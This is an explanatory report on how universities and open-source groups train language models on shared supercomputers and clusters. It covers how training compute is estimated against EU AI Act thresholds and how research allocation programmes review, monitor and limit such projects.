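# Oversight of academic and open-source model training on general-purpose compute

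## Shared computers, training runs and how their size is counted

Universities, public research institutes and volunteer communities train artificial-intelligence models, mostly language models, and publish them for anyone to use. Few of these groups own a machine built for the job, so most share computers with climate modellers, physicists or paying customers. Oversight can come from the computer's owner, from the authorities that enforce AI laws, and from the cloud company if a team rents its machines. Much of this oversight depends on how much arithmetic was used to train the model, which is always estimated. For Apertus, a well-documented Swiss model, leaving out one factor makes the estimate three times too large.

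### Three kinds of shared computer

General-purpose compute is computing capacity open to many users and many kinds of work, rather than reserved for one mission. The chips that matter for AI are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many small calculations at once. Computing centres measure their use in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one chip working for one hour.

A university cluster is a set of linked servers that one institution buys and runs for its own staff and students. They log in with a university account, submit a job and wait in a queue. Most clusters are far too small to train a large model from scratch, but they can train small models and adapt existing ones.

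A national research supercomputer serves scientists from many institutions, usually at public expense. Scientists apply for an allocation, which is a grant of computing hours with conditions attached. Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, is one of the largest in Europe, with 10,752 GPUs of the type used to train Apertus. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with the uniform, single-purpose AI clusters of the big commercial operators. The centre's engineers use software to divide Alps into separate platforms for conventional simulation, for weather and climate, and for machine learning. They can move servers between platforms, and did so to finish Apertus on time. Other users' jobs slowed the training by crowding the shared file system, and preparing the training text temporarily reduced other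 users' access to their files.

The remaining option is to rent GPU time from a commercial cloud company, which sells it by the hour to almost anyone who can pay. The user signs a contract instead of writing a research proposal. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a language model of that name, assumes a price of €2 per GPU hour, or €500,000 for a run of 250,000 GPU hours. At that rate, the main Apertus run, which used about 6 million GPU hours, would have cost about €12 million, and probably more because its chips are newer.

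### What a training run does

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The Apertus vocabulary has 131,072 tokens. During a training run, software feeds the model a batch of text, compares its prediction of each next token with the token that follows, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats the step with new text. The largest Apertus model went through about 1.1 million such steps, each covering 8.4 million tokens at first and 16.8 million later.

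That long first stage is pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as questions paired with good answers. It needs much less computing and can start from somebody else's model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes an ambitious example, in which a team at the information company Thomson Reuters, in partnership with Imperial College London, retrained an existing Chinese model on no more than 368 GPUs. The team put the cost of the final run at under $450,000, although the whole development, including staff and experiments, cost about $40 million.

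The existing model was available to them because it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. A fully open model also comes with its code, its documentation, and either its training data or a recipe for assembling the data. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of open-weight models often disclose little about the training data beyond the number of tokens. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters but cannot determine the number of training tokens from them, so an outsider estimating the size of the run has to rely on the developer's figure. With a fully open model, the outsider can at least check that figure against the data or the recipe.

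### FLOP and FLOP/s

The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures how fast a machine is. FLOP and FLOP/s differ in the same way as distance and speed, but they are easy to confuse, partly because many authors write "FLOPs" for either.

NVIDIA's H100, a common chip for AI training, has a theoretical peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The largest Apertus model took about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. One H100 running continuously at its peak would need about 216 years to do that. Using thousands of chips cuts the time to months but doesn't change the total number of operations. Compute thresholds in laws refer to this total, called the training compute.

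### The two standard estimates

Nobody counts the operations one by one as they happen. Developers estimate them, either from the design of the model or from the use of the hardware, and the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, accepts both methods. The first is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, explain where the six comes from. Passing one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change costs about twice as much, so four more.

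The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. This usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%.

A bigger error is possible with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, P has to be the number of active parameters. The Thomson team started from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Using the total in the formula would overstate that model's training compute by a factor of about 23.

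The second estimate starts from the machine:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. Utilisation is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20–60%. Llama 3.1 reached 38–43%, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), while the EngGPT2 run averaged around 21%.

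H needs some care too, since a chip's peak depends on how many digits each number carries. Halving the length of the numbers typically doubles the speed. Alps has a measured speed of 4.34 × 10^17 FLOP/s in the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulation uses. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, its GPUs have a combined peak of roughly 1.1 × 10^19, some 25 times as much. Someone who took H from a ranking of supercomputers would get the wrong answer by a wide margin. (The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.)

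The first method can be used before training begins, because it needs only the training plan. The second doesn't require knowing the model's design, and a compute provider (whoever rents or grants the computing time) can supply much of the information, but it counts everything the chips did as one total. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, though the difference varied considerably between models. This average is roughly the size of the error the Commission tolerates, since it asks for an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

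### Apertus 70B, counted both ways

Apertus is a family of fully open models that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published in September 2025. The largest has 70 billion parameters. It is a dense model, so all of them are active for every token, and its pretraining covered 15 trillion tokens. The first formula gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

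The technical report *Apertus* (2025) gives a slightly higher figure, 6.74 × 10^24, from a short program that adds up the operations in each part of the model. Attention accounts for nearly all of the difference. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the number of attention operations per token as 12 × layers × width × length of text. With Apertus's 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and passages of 4,096 tokens, that comes to 3.2 × 10^10 per token, or 4.8 × 10^23 over the run. Adding this to the short formula's result gives 6.8 × 10^24, within 1% of the published count.

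For the hardware estimate, the technical report puts the main run at around 6 million GPU hours, and Coles and colleagues at over 6 million. The chips were NVIDIA GH200s, whose GPU is of the same generation as the H100, so the H100's peak serves for H. Six million hours are 2.16 × 10^10 seconds, and at full peak speed

(2.16 × 10^10) × (9.9 × 10^14) = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is more than three times the other result. The two agree if utilisation was about 30%, which a separate figure in the report makes plausible. On 4,096 GPUs, training ran at 723 tokens per second per GPU. Each token takes about 4.5 × 10^11 operations, so each GPU was doing about 3.2 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 33% of its peak. At that pace, 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million GPU hours, close to the reported total.

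The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Whether Apertus 70B exceeded that threshold depends on whether the count includes utilisation (U). With U, the count is about a third below the threshold, and adding the Commission's full 30% margin to the published figure raises it only to 8.8 × 10^24. Without U, the count is twice the threshold. The Commission's formula includes U, so the lower figure is the right one, but a supercomputing centre that had only its own records of GPU hours and a chip's data sheet would arrive at the higher one.

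The same mistake matters for much smaller models. EngGPT2's report gives its total training compute as 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Multiplying its 250,000 GPU-hours by the full peak speed of its A100 chips (3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s) would give about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the 10^23 FLOP level at which the Commission's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose.

A subtler mistake is to take the hours from one period and the utilisation from another. The 6 million hours leave out failures, downtime and model loading time, and the Apertus report calls the figure an underestimate. With overheads included, it estimates that the model could realistically train in 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, which is 8.8 million GPU hours. Multiplying those hours by the 33% utilisation of a smoothly running job gives about 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold, even though the model and its 15 trillion training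 tokens are the same. Average utilisation over the longer period would be nearer 21%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records a smaller effect of this kind in another training run, where utilisation was 21% in steady operation but 18% when the average included the slow warm-up after each restart.

The margin has also been shrinking. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the next version, lists another 1.5 million GPU hours of continued pretraining for the 70-billion-parameter model. If utilisation was again about 30%, which is a guess, that would add about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the running total to around 8.3 × 10^24 before any fine-tuning. If that estimate is 30% too low, the true total is above 10^25.

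### Why lawmakers count compute

Lawmakers want to identify the models most likely to be dangerous, ideally before release, but they can measure little that early. Erben and colleagues set out the case for using training compute. More of it has tended to produce more capable models. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as compute providers can check it without seeing trade secrets. It also tracks cost, so duties tied to it fall mainly on well-funded developers. Erben and colleagues think no other available measure does as well on all these points, but they acknowledge that better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, and that a comparatively small amount of training after pretraining can now improve a model considerably. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports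 that the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but uses it as the most appropriate approach for now.

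## How university and community groups train and publish models

Apertus is an unusually well-documented case of public institutions training a large model on a computer they share with other scientists. The main run took about three months, but preparation began in 2024. Pretraining ran from March to early August 2025, and the team published the models in early September. Coles and colleagues, many of whom work at the supercomputing centre, say the core of the project took roughly eight months.

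### Machine time and data

Apertus is a project of the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme in which the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL work with the national supercomputing centre. The centre built the machine-learning platform on its Alps supercomputer for this programme. Apertus was the first project to take a large language model through every stage of development there.

Alps runs jobs through a scheduler, which ends each job when its time slot is up, so the team trained the model in a chain of jobs. Shortly before each slot ended, the training script saved a checkpoint, a full copy of the model's current state, and the next job resumed from it. The script also saved a checkpoint every 250 steps to limit the work lost in a crash. Special queue priorities helped the next job in the chain to start.

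Most of the training text came from existing archives. *Apertus* reports that the team used only openly available data, covering about 1,800 languages, and that about 40% of it is not in English. The team filtered out toxic text, personal information and material without a permissive licence. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, and the team applied current exclusions even to text that an archive had collected earlier. Crawling from Alps to look up these files was heavy enough to alarm outside internet providers. Opting out now does not affect models already published, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. To make the models less likely to repeat their sources word for word, the team trained them with the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the error calculation.

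Software then converted the text into tokens. With the best settings the team found, this took about 60 node-hours (a node here is a server with four GPUs) and filled about 63 terabytes of disk. The main training run took far more computing time, but tokenization strained shared storage, so Coles and colleagues advised planning it as carefully as the training.

### The main run

The first production runs were in effect trials. Their speed varied widely even with the same model and settings, mostly because of problems with the machine. Engineers reduced crowding on the shared file system by moving the training text to flash storage. A faulty NVIDIA library crashed some jobs at launch, and crashes became more likely as the number of GPUs grew, until they were nearly certain. Nodes also failed because of a flaw in the Linux kernel. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest kernel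 version validated for Alps still contained it.

Much of this was beyond what ordinary users could do, so the centre's engineers became part of the project. They patched drivers, rewrote a component of the model that had stopped it from running with some software versions, and put up screens around their offices showing training progress against the deadlines. Coles and colleagues list twelve authors from the centre, eleven of whom are also listed on *Apertus*. A host this involved knows much about what is running on its machine, but it also has a stake in the project's success.

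Once the system was stable, the team tested the 70-billion-parameter model on 32 to 4,096 GPUs. With 4,096 GPUs, training achieved about 80% of the ideal speed-up. That many GPUs took up 38% of the main GPU section of Alps, leaving less for other users.

To give Apertus extra nodes before its release date, the engineers had to relabel the nodes in the management software and reconfigure them by hand. Moving nodes also let them guarantee the project enough capacity to make some progress when other urgent work took up most of the machine. Some of that work was connected with the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for supercomputing research. A storm also interrupted the centre's lake-water cooling.

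### Post-training and release

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not yet good at following instructions. Post-training teaches it to follow them. Developers first train the model on example answers, then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and software adjusts the weights to favour the better ones.

The Apertus team screened its example answers for licence problems, overlap with test questions and ideologically sensitive content. Volunteers labelled a sample, and the team used their labels to compare several automatic classifiers. It chose one based on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to label the full dataset. A fully open model can therefore depend on labels from a model whose training data nobody outside Alibaba can inspect.

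Reinforcement learning brought new faults because the available software had rarely been run on large research computers. In one case, programs on the same node chose network ports at random and sometimes picked the same one. The chance of a clash was about 0.6% in a small job and about 78% in a job on 256 nodes.

The team published the weights, the training code and the means of rebuilding the data, under a licence that allows commercial use. Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre's announcement, describes it as an extension of the first release that can also interpret images and audio and is better at reasoning and using software tools. The team had also recently released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 smaller models. The Canton of Ticino already uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents in-house, and a Basel news outlet runs it on its own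 hardware to search years of parliamentary transcripts. The centre has also begun to offer version 1.5 to its users as an online service, so it now hosts the training, helps develop the model and operates it.

### A university institute with its own cluster

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi works on a similar scale without a national supercomputer. Its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), founded in May 2025, has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that the institute trained on a cluster of NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The institute pretrained the model on 12.25 trillion tokens and used another 2.7 trillion in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training with more selective data and longer texts.

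Its successor, K2 Horizon, is a family of six models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The institute trained them on servers of the same type, in a cluster that also runs other work. *K2-Horizon* (2026) explains that the training jobs had their own accounts and priority levels, which determine which jobs run first and which can be interrupted. The institute doesn't have to win an allocation from an outside committee to use the cluster.

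According to the report, the main problem during training was loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. Software checked for them every 30 minutes and restarted training from a recent checkpoint when the error stayed high. Restarting from a recent checkpoint was not enough 40 times during pretraining of the largest model, and the run had to go back further, once by 4,217 steps, or about 1% of the run. At one point the run restarted more than 40 times from the same checkpoint before engineers chose an earlier one. The discarded steps used computing time but are not included in the final count of training tokens.

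About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining text are synthetic, generated by the institute with software, mostly other language models. For the mathematics data it used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and it did not check the solutions against reference answers. The team reasoned that a solution with a wrong result still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that strict filtering would make the data less varied.

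The institute's description of the release ran ahead of the release itself. On 3 September 2026, MBZUAI (2026) announced that every model came with its weights, code, training data and methodology. The download pages from that month tell a different story:

- For the 375B flagship, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* offered the final checkpoint and promised the data, the training code and intermediate checkpoints for later.
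- IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B* made the same promise for the 36B model.
- For the 32B model, the final weights were not out either, and IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* contained a preliminary version.
- The 7B model was further along, with intermediate checkpoints already available according to IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*.

By November most of the gap had closed. *K2-Horizon* links to final weights for all six models, 380 checkpoints, the logs of 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data. For the mid-training and post-training data, the institute has published only the software that produced them, so anyone who wants the data has to generate them again. That takes computing time, and text newly sampled from a language model will not match the original exactly. Outsiders can therefore inspect the pretraining data, but much of the exact text that later shaped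 the models' behaviour is unavailable to them.

### Public money and national machines

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, develops the fully open Olmo language models. It leads the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure (OMAI) project with partners at four US universities. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that the project's new cluster began operating in May 2026, with $152 million in funding. Of this, $77 million came from NVIDIA, whose chips the cluster uses, and the rest from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. Cirrascale Cloud Services, a commercial company, helps run the cluster. Because a government agency, a chip maker, a cloud company and a non-profit are all involved, the cluster does not fit neatly into any one category of compute provider.

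Ai2 lets users download the products of each training stage of Olmo 3, from pretraining to the final versions. A researcher can go back to the stage at which a behaviour appeared and train a different version from there.

The OpenLLM-France consortium trained Lucie 7B, a model for French and other European languages, on Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer run by the research organisation CNRS. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) puts the training campaign at 574,564 GPU hours over about three months. This was about 5% of the annual capacity of the machine's H100 section. The paper also estimates the run's emissions at 21 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, including a share of the emissions from making the hardware. A national centre can evidently account for a single project's computing use and emissions in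 some detail.

GPU hours are a poor guide to the size of this run, however. Training a model with seven billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens takes about 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP. H100s at full speed could do more than twenty times as much in the hours recorded, so the implied utilisation is about 5%, far below the usual range. Either the run was very inefficient or the recorded hours include a lot of other work. An estimate based on those hours and a typical 30% utilisation would overstate the model's training compute by a factor of six.

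### Donated and pooled machines

Some groups have no institutional computer. EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online community of volunteers. In 2022 it published GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model trained on 96 GPUs that the cloud company CoreWeave provided. Marin, a project led from Stanford University and launched in 2025, trained its first 8-billion-parameter model on chips from a Google programme for researchers. Marin plans and records its experiments in public, including those that fail.

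Other groups pool machines over the internet. GPUs in one training run normally exchange data at every step, and home or office connections are far too slow for that. One solution is for each site to train its own copy of the model for a hundred steps or so, then average the changes across sites and send the result back to everyone. The start-up Prime Intellect used this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens with machines on three continents. The training used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the compute used for Apertus 70B. No single host carries the whole run, so it is harder to say who should check it.

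### How large the models are

The table covers the models trained on institutional machines. The Apertus 70B figure comes from its developers. The others come from the standard formula, applied to pretraining and mid-training and counting only active parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Host machine | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | Alps | Weights, code, data pipelines |
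| Apertus 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Alps | Same as Apertus 70B |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | 15.0 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | H200 cluster used by IFM | Weights, training data, training history |
| K2 Horizon 375B-A23B | 375 billion (23.6 billion active) | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | H200 servers used by IFM | Weights, 68 checkpoints, logs, code, pretraining data; pipelines for later data |
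| K2 Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10^24 | Same as above | Same, with 69 checkpoints |
| K2 Horizon 36B-A4B | 36 billion (4.7 billion active) | 23.8 trillion | 6.7 × 10^23 | Same as above | Same, with 69 checkpoints |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 7 billion | 23.8 trillion | 9.9 × 10^23 | Same as above | Same, with 70 checkpoints |
| K2 Horizon 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 23.8 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 | Same as above | Same, with 68 checkpoints |
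| K2 Horizon 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5.6 trillion | 3.0 × 10^22 | Same as above | Same, with 36 checkpoints |
| Lucie 7B | 7 billion | 2.3 trillion | 9.7 × 10^22 | Jean Zay | Open-source release |

The parameter count in a model's name is a poor guide to its training compute. K2 Horizon's 375B flagship took only about half as much compute to train as the 32B model in the same family, because it uses few of its parameters for each token and was trained on less text.

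The K2 figures are also somewhat low. The formula leaves out attention, which adds more compute here because the institute trained these models on passages of up to 524,288 tokens. Counting attention over the full length of every passage raises the estimate for K2-V2 to about 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP and that for the K2 Horizon flagship from 2.4 × 10^24 to about 4.2 × 10^24. These are closer to upper limits, since a long passage can consist of several shorter documents that the software processes separately. Attention could add up to 75% to the original estimates, far more than the few per cent it added for Llama 3.1.

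### The gap to industry

Most academic work on large models is done at a far smaller scale than Apertus. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers on foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many tasks. The papers were accepted at eight leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median was four GPUs per paper, about a thousandth of Apertus's peak. Only about 13% of the papers dealt with pretraining. Academic groups wrote more than three times as many papers as companies did, but companies dominated the research that used the most computing power.

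Even the best-equipped public centres are small by commercial standards. The main GPU section of Alps has 10,752 GPUs and Jean Zay's H100 section has 1,456, while Coles and colleagues cite commercial plans for data centres with 100,000. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B took nearly six times as much training compute as Apertus 70B. Training the Llama model at the speed Apertus reached would occupy every GPU in the main section of Alps for about four months, or all of Jean Zay's H100s for more than two and a half years. Either would be hard for a public centre to justify to its other users.

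The gap has widened. The research group Epoch AI estimated that companies held about 80% of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers in 2025, up from about 40% in 2019. Stanford's AI Index attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to companies, up from 60% in 2023.

Models trained with less compute do not always perform much worse. On Toolathlon-Verified, a test of using software tools over many steps, the K2 Horizon flagship scored 65.3%, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at 64.8%. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, K2 Horizon scored 8.6% and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 22.9%. These are the institute's own comparisons, but they include tests on which its model does badly. In the CSCS announcement about Apertus, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says the model is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models.

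All these figures for finished models understate a project's total compute, because developers run many experiments first. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work. At that rate, a project needs about five and a half times the compute of its final run. This is best read as a high case rather than an average, because the estimate comes from internal research and appears in a post arguing that open groups use compute better by sharing such work. K2 Horizon shows why the experiments are hard to avoid. The team forecast that the data mix that worked best in trials with 1.5-billion-parameter models would be the worst of three candidates at 32 billion.

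Hao and colleagues found that only 16.5% of papers included the number of GPUs used. They also surveyed authors and compared the answers with the published figures for 140 papers. In 46% of these, the authors reported using more GPUs than were listed in the paper. Some explained that they had left experiments out of the final version, or had reported only the setup behind most of the results.

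## What the owners of shared research computers check

Papers often don't report how much computing was used to train a model, but the owner of a shared research computer usually knows, because it granted the hours and logged their use. The owner can also reject a project before training starts, when no weights exist that would need to be recalled. Research centres designed the allocation process to share out scarce capacity, and it provides information about training projects only as a by-product.

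Rules differ between programmes. ACCESS allocates time on US research machines, many of them funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF). The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF also leads, began in 2024 as a pilot combining federal machines with services from companies. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) centres on two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The EU and European countries buy and share supercomputers through EuroHPC. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, runs a large cluster mainly for its own members.

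### Who may apply

ACCESS accepts applications from researchers and teachers at US universities, non-profits, federal research centres and companies, from graduate students upwards. Companies must publish their results. An applicant's email address must match their institution. Foreign colleagues can join if a US researcher plays a substantive part in the project and if they have no association with anyone on any of five US government lists, including the state sponsors of terrorism and the Entity List of organisations under export restrictions.

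Since an NSF notice of July 2025, people without an institution cannot lead or join a project. A volunteer community that forms online, as EleutherAI did in 2020, could now use these machines only through members with an eligible employer or university. Lawmakers have proposed similar identity checks for commercial cloud companies.

The NAIRR pilot has similar rules. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026) explain in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* that all users must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States, but they need citizenship for only a few of the machines. The UK government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026), requires projects to take place in the UK and aim to deliver benefits there. EuroHPC is open to scientific, industrial and public-sector users in Europe, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*.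 At the Kempner Institute, access depends on a direct relationship with the institute, and a committee considers outside collaborators case by case.

### What goes into a proposal

A full NAIRR research proposal is at most three pages long. It covers the scientific goal, the computing and storage required, the support the team will need, and the team members, including students. Applicants must disclose whether the project involves export-controlled code, proprietary data or health records. At least two reviewers then assess how well the project fits the pilot's focus areas, whether it is ready to start, whether the approach is feasible, whether it needs these resources, how experienced the team is, and whether the resource estimate is reasonable.

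Requests are commonly rejected because of their estimate of computing time. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, give a flawed example in which a team requests 18,000 node-hours on servers with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU hours, but the earlier experiments it cites as evidence total no more than 5,600 GPU hours. In an example they rate as excellent, the team measures about 500 GPU hours for one training run, plans 200 runs and divides them between two machines.

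A reviewer with numbers like these has most of what they need to estimate training compute from hardware. But applicants give their requirements in GPU hours, node-hours, terabytes, tokens, credits or dollars, and nobody has to convert them into FLOP, so a committee could approve a run above a legal compute threshold without realising it.

ACCESS reviewers apply four criteria: suitable methods, a suitable research plan, efficient use of the machine, and consistency with the grant that pays for the research. If that grant has already been through merit review, they don't reconsider the intellectual case for the project. It would then be up to the funder to consider whether a model should exist.

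### Larger requests get closer review

ACCESS has four tiers. The smallest, Explore, requires only an abstract, while a full panel of volunteer experts reviews requests for the largest, Maximize. Panelists cannot review requests from their own institutions. When the panel recommends far more computing time than is available, a formula cuts large awards more than small ones.

EuroHPC's routes follow the same pattern. EuroHPC JU has a committee of scientists and engineers rank proposals for ordinary large projects by scientific and technical excellence. Its separate AI route is quicker, and EuroHPC JU lists the criteria as excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. The other European timings in the table come from EUSPA (2026), the EU's space programme agency.

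| Route | Basis of the decision | Time to decision | Length of grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore | Abstract | Usually within two weeks | Length of the research grant, or 12 months at a time without one |
| ACCESS Discover | One-page description | Same | Same |
| ACCESS Accelerate | Three to five pages, read by committee members | Same | Same |
| ACCESS Maximize | Full proposal, discussed by a panel | Two rounds a year | Usually 12 months |
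| NAIRR Start-Up | Online form and an optional page | Within two weeks | Up to 3 months |
| NAIRR research | Up to three pages, at least two reviewers | Within three months | Up to 12 months |
| EuroHPC Benchmark | First come, first served | Two weeks after a monthly cut-off | 2 or 3 months |
| EuroHPC Development | First come, first served | Same | 6 or 12 months |
| EuroHPC Regular | Peer review and ranking | Four months | 12 months |
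| EuroHPC AI for Science | Technical review and peer review | Access within a month of the cut-off | 6 months |

EuroHPC also has an Extreme Scale route for the most demanding projects. Its benchmark grants exist partly to prepare for larger grants, since applicants use the test results in their next proposal.

AIRR publishes its limits in GPU hours, so it is possible to work out what they mean for a training run. Gateway, for first-time users and tests, allows 10,000 hours. Rapid Access, for small and medium-sized companies, allows 20,000. The Innovator route, which closed to applications in January 2026, went up to 150,000. Isambard-AI uses the same GH200 chips as Alps. At 30% utilisation, 150,000 hours come to

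(150,000 × 3,600) × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is just above the European Commission's 10^23 FLOP level for general-purpose models. The two routes still open allow about 1 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The main Apertus run used 40 times the Innovator maximum.

Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips and could supply Apertus's 6 million GPU hours in under seven weeks if it did nothing else. The limits on the access routes rule this out, although the government says it will add routes for larger projects.

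The NAIRR pilot's hardware limits the size of training runs. The largest group of H100-class chips on its list of federally supported machines is the 608 in the Vista system in Texas, which would need more than 13 months to supply as many GPU hours as the Apertus run used. One of the pilot's partners pledged a million GPU hours, according to NSF, about a sixth of that total. A model on that scale needs a special arrangement, such as the platform that the Swiss centre built for the Swiss AI Initiative.

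All these programmes decide how closely to review a project mainly by how much machine time applicants request. This is a sensible way to share a scarce resource but a poor guide to risk. For example, fine-tuning an existing open-weight model to remove its safeguards might fit within an Explore grant, and the reviewers would see only an abstract.

### Conditions of use, monitoring and reports

All ACCESS users accept the terms of use when they join and again every year. Under ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), they may do only work that fits the goals of their approved request, and they may not use the machines for financial gain. They are responsible for finding out which export-control and health-privacy laws apply to their work. The lead researcher must vet everyone who joins the project.

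Each centre adds its own terms. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) permits only legal and ethical research, though its policy doesn't explain what would make a model unethical to train. It holds lead researchers accountable for what their users do. Users have no expectation of privacy from authorised staff for anything they store on its systems, so these staff may open a training set or a checkpoint, but the policy doesn't require them to. The policy's revision history shows that the centre added cryptocurrencies in 2018, which gives an idea of the misuse that has worried operators.

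Reports give the owner another chance to look at a project. In its three smaller tiers, ACCESS awards up to half of the available credits at the start. To get the rest, the lead researcher submits up to three pages on the work so far, how the machines contributed, any publications in progress and the plan for finishing. A training project might have a half-trained model by then that would be convenient to test, but the rules don't require test results. A final report has to mention significant departures from the plan.

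NAIRR project teams also submit progress reports and a final report. Kempner faculty report once a year, with links to publications, code and data. The owner can tell from these reports whether the team used its time productively, but most arrive too late to influence the choice of training data.

Owners can act quickly when they find misuse. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) can suspend a user without notice, delete files and report the matter to an employer or the police. The Kempner Institute can cancel a team's GPU reservation if the team uses it for anything outside the approved project. A team that loses access can't continue training on that machine, but it may already have copied the weights elsewhere.

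At Kempner, everyday jobs don't need a project proposal at all. The scheduler divides capacity between groups of users, with 70% for the institute's directors, its investigators and the associate faculty who have helped pay for the cluster. Only a team that wants to reserve a large number of GPUs has to apply to the cluster committee, and it must show that Harvard's other machines cannot do the job. The committee may pause reservations in the two weeks before major conference deadlines, when everybody wants the machine. (These are the rules for the 2024–25 academic year.)

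### The crawling incident on Alps

The Apertus team used Alps to fetch current robots.txt files from a very large number of sites so that it could respect website owners' wishes. Coles and colleagues report that the traffic set off alerts at outside internet providers because it resembled a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a target with requests until it stops working. The host centre's external connection can carry 400 gigabits per second, enough to put a significant load on a provider.

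If the providers had blacklisted the centre's internet addresses, scientists with no part in Apertus would have lost access to outside services they relied on. The centre's staff concluded they needed explicit policies and active monitoring to prevent this kind of unintended use. They have since changed their procedures and monitoring, though Coles and colleagues don't describe the new rules.

Operators could notice this problem because it showed up in network traffic and threatened other users. Most of what the centre monitors also concerns how the system is running. Its engineers track training speed, storage, network faults and server temperature. Before a job started, software checked that at least 90% of each GPU's memory was available. The centre is also developing tools to estimate how fully a program uses the chips. All these readings could be identical for a harmless model and a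 dangerous one of the same size and design.

The centre also lets machine-learning users bring their own software, packaged in containers, instead of requiring a standard set. This suits a fast-moving field, but it means the operator doesn't choose which programs run on its machine.

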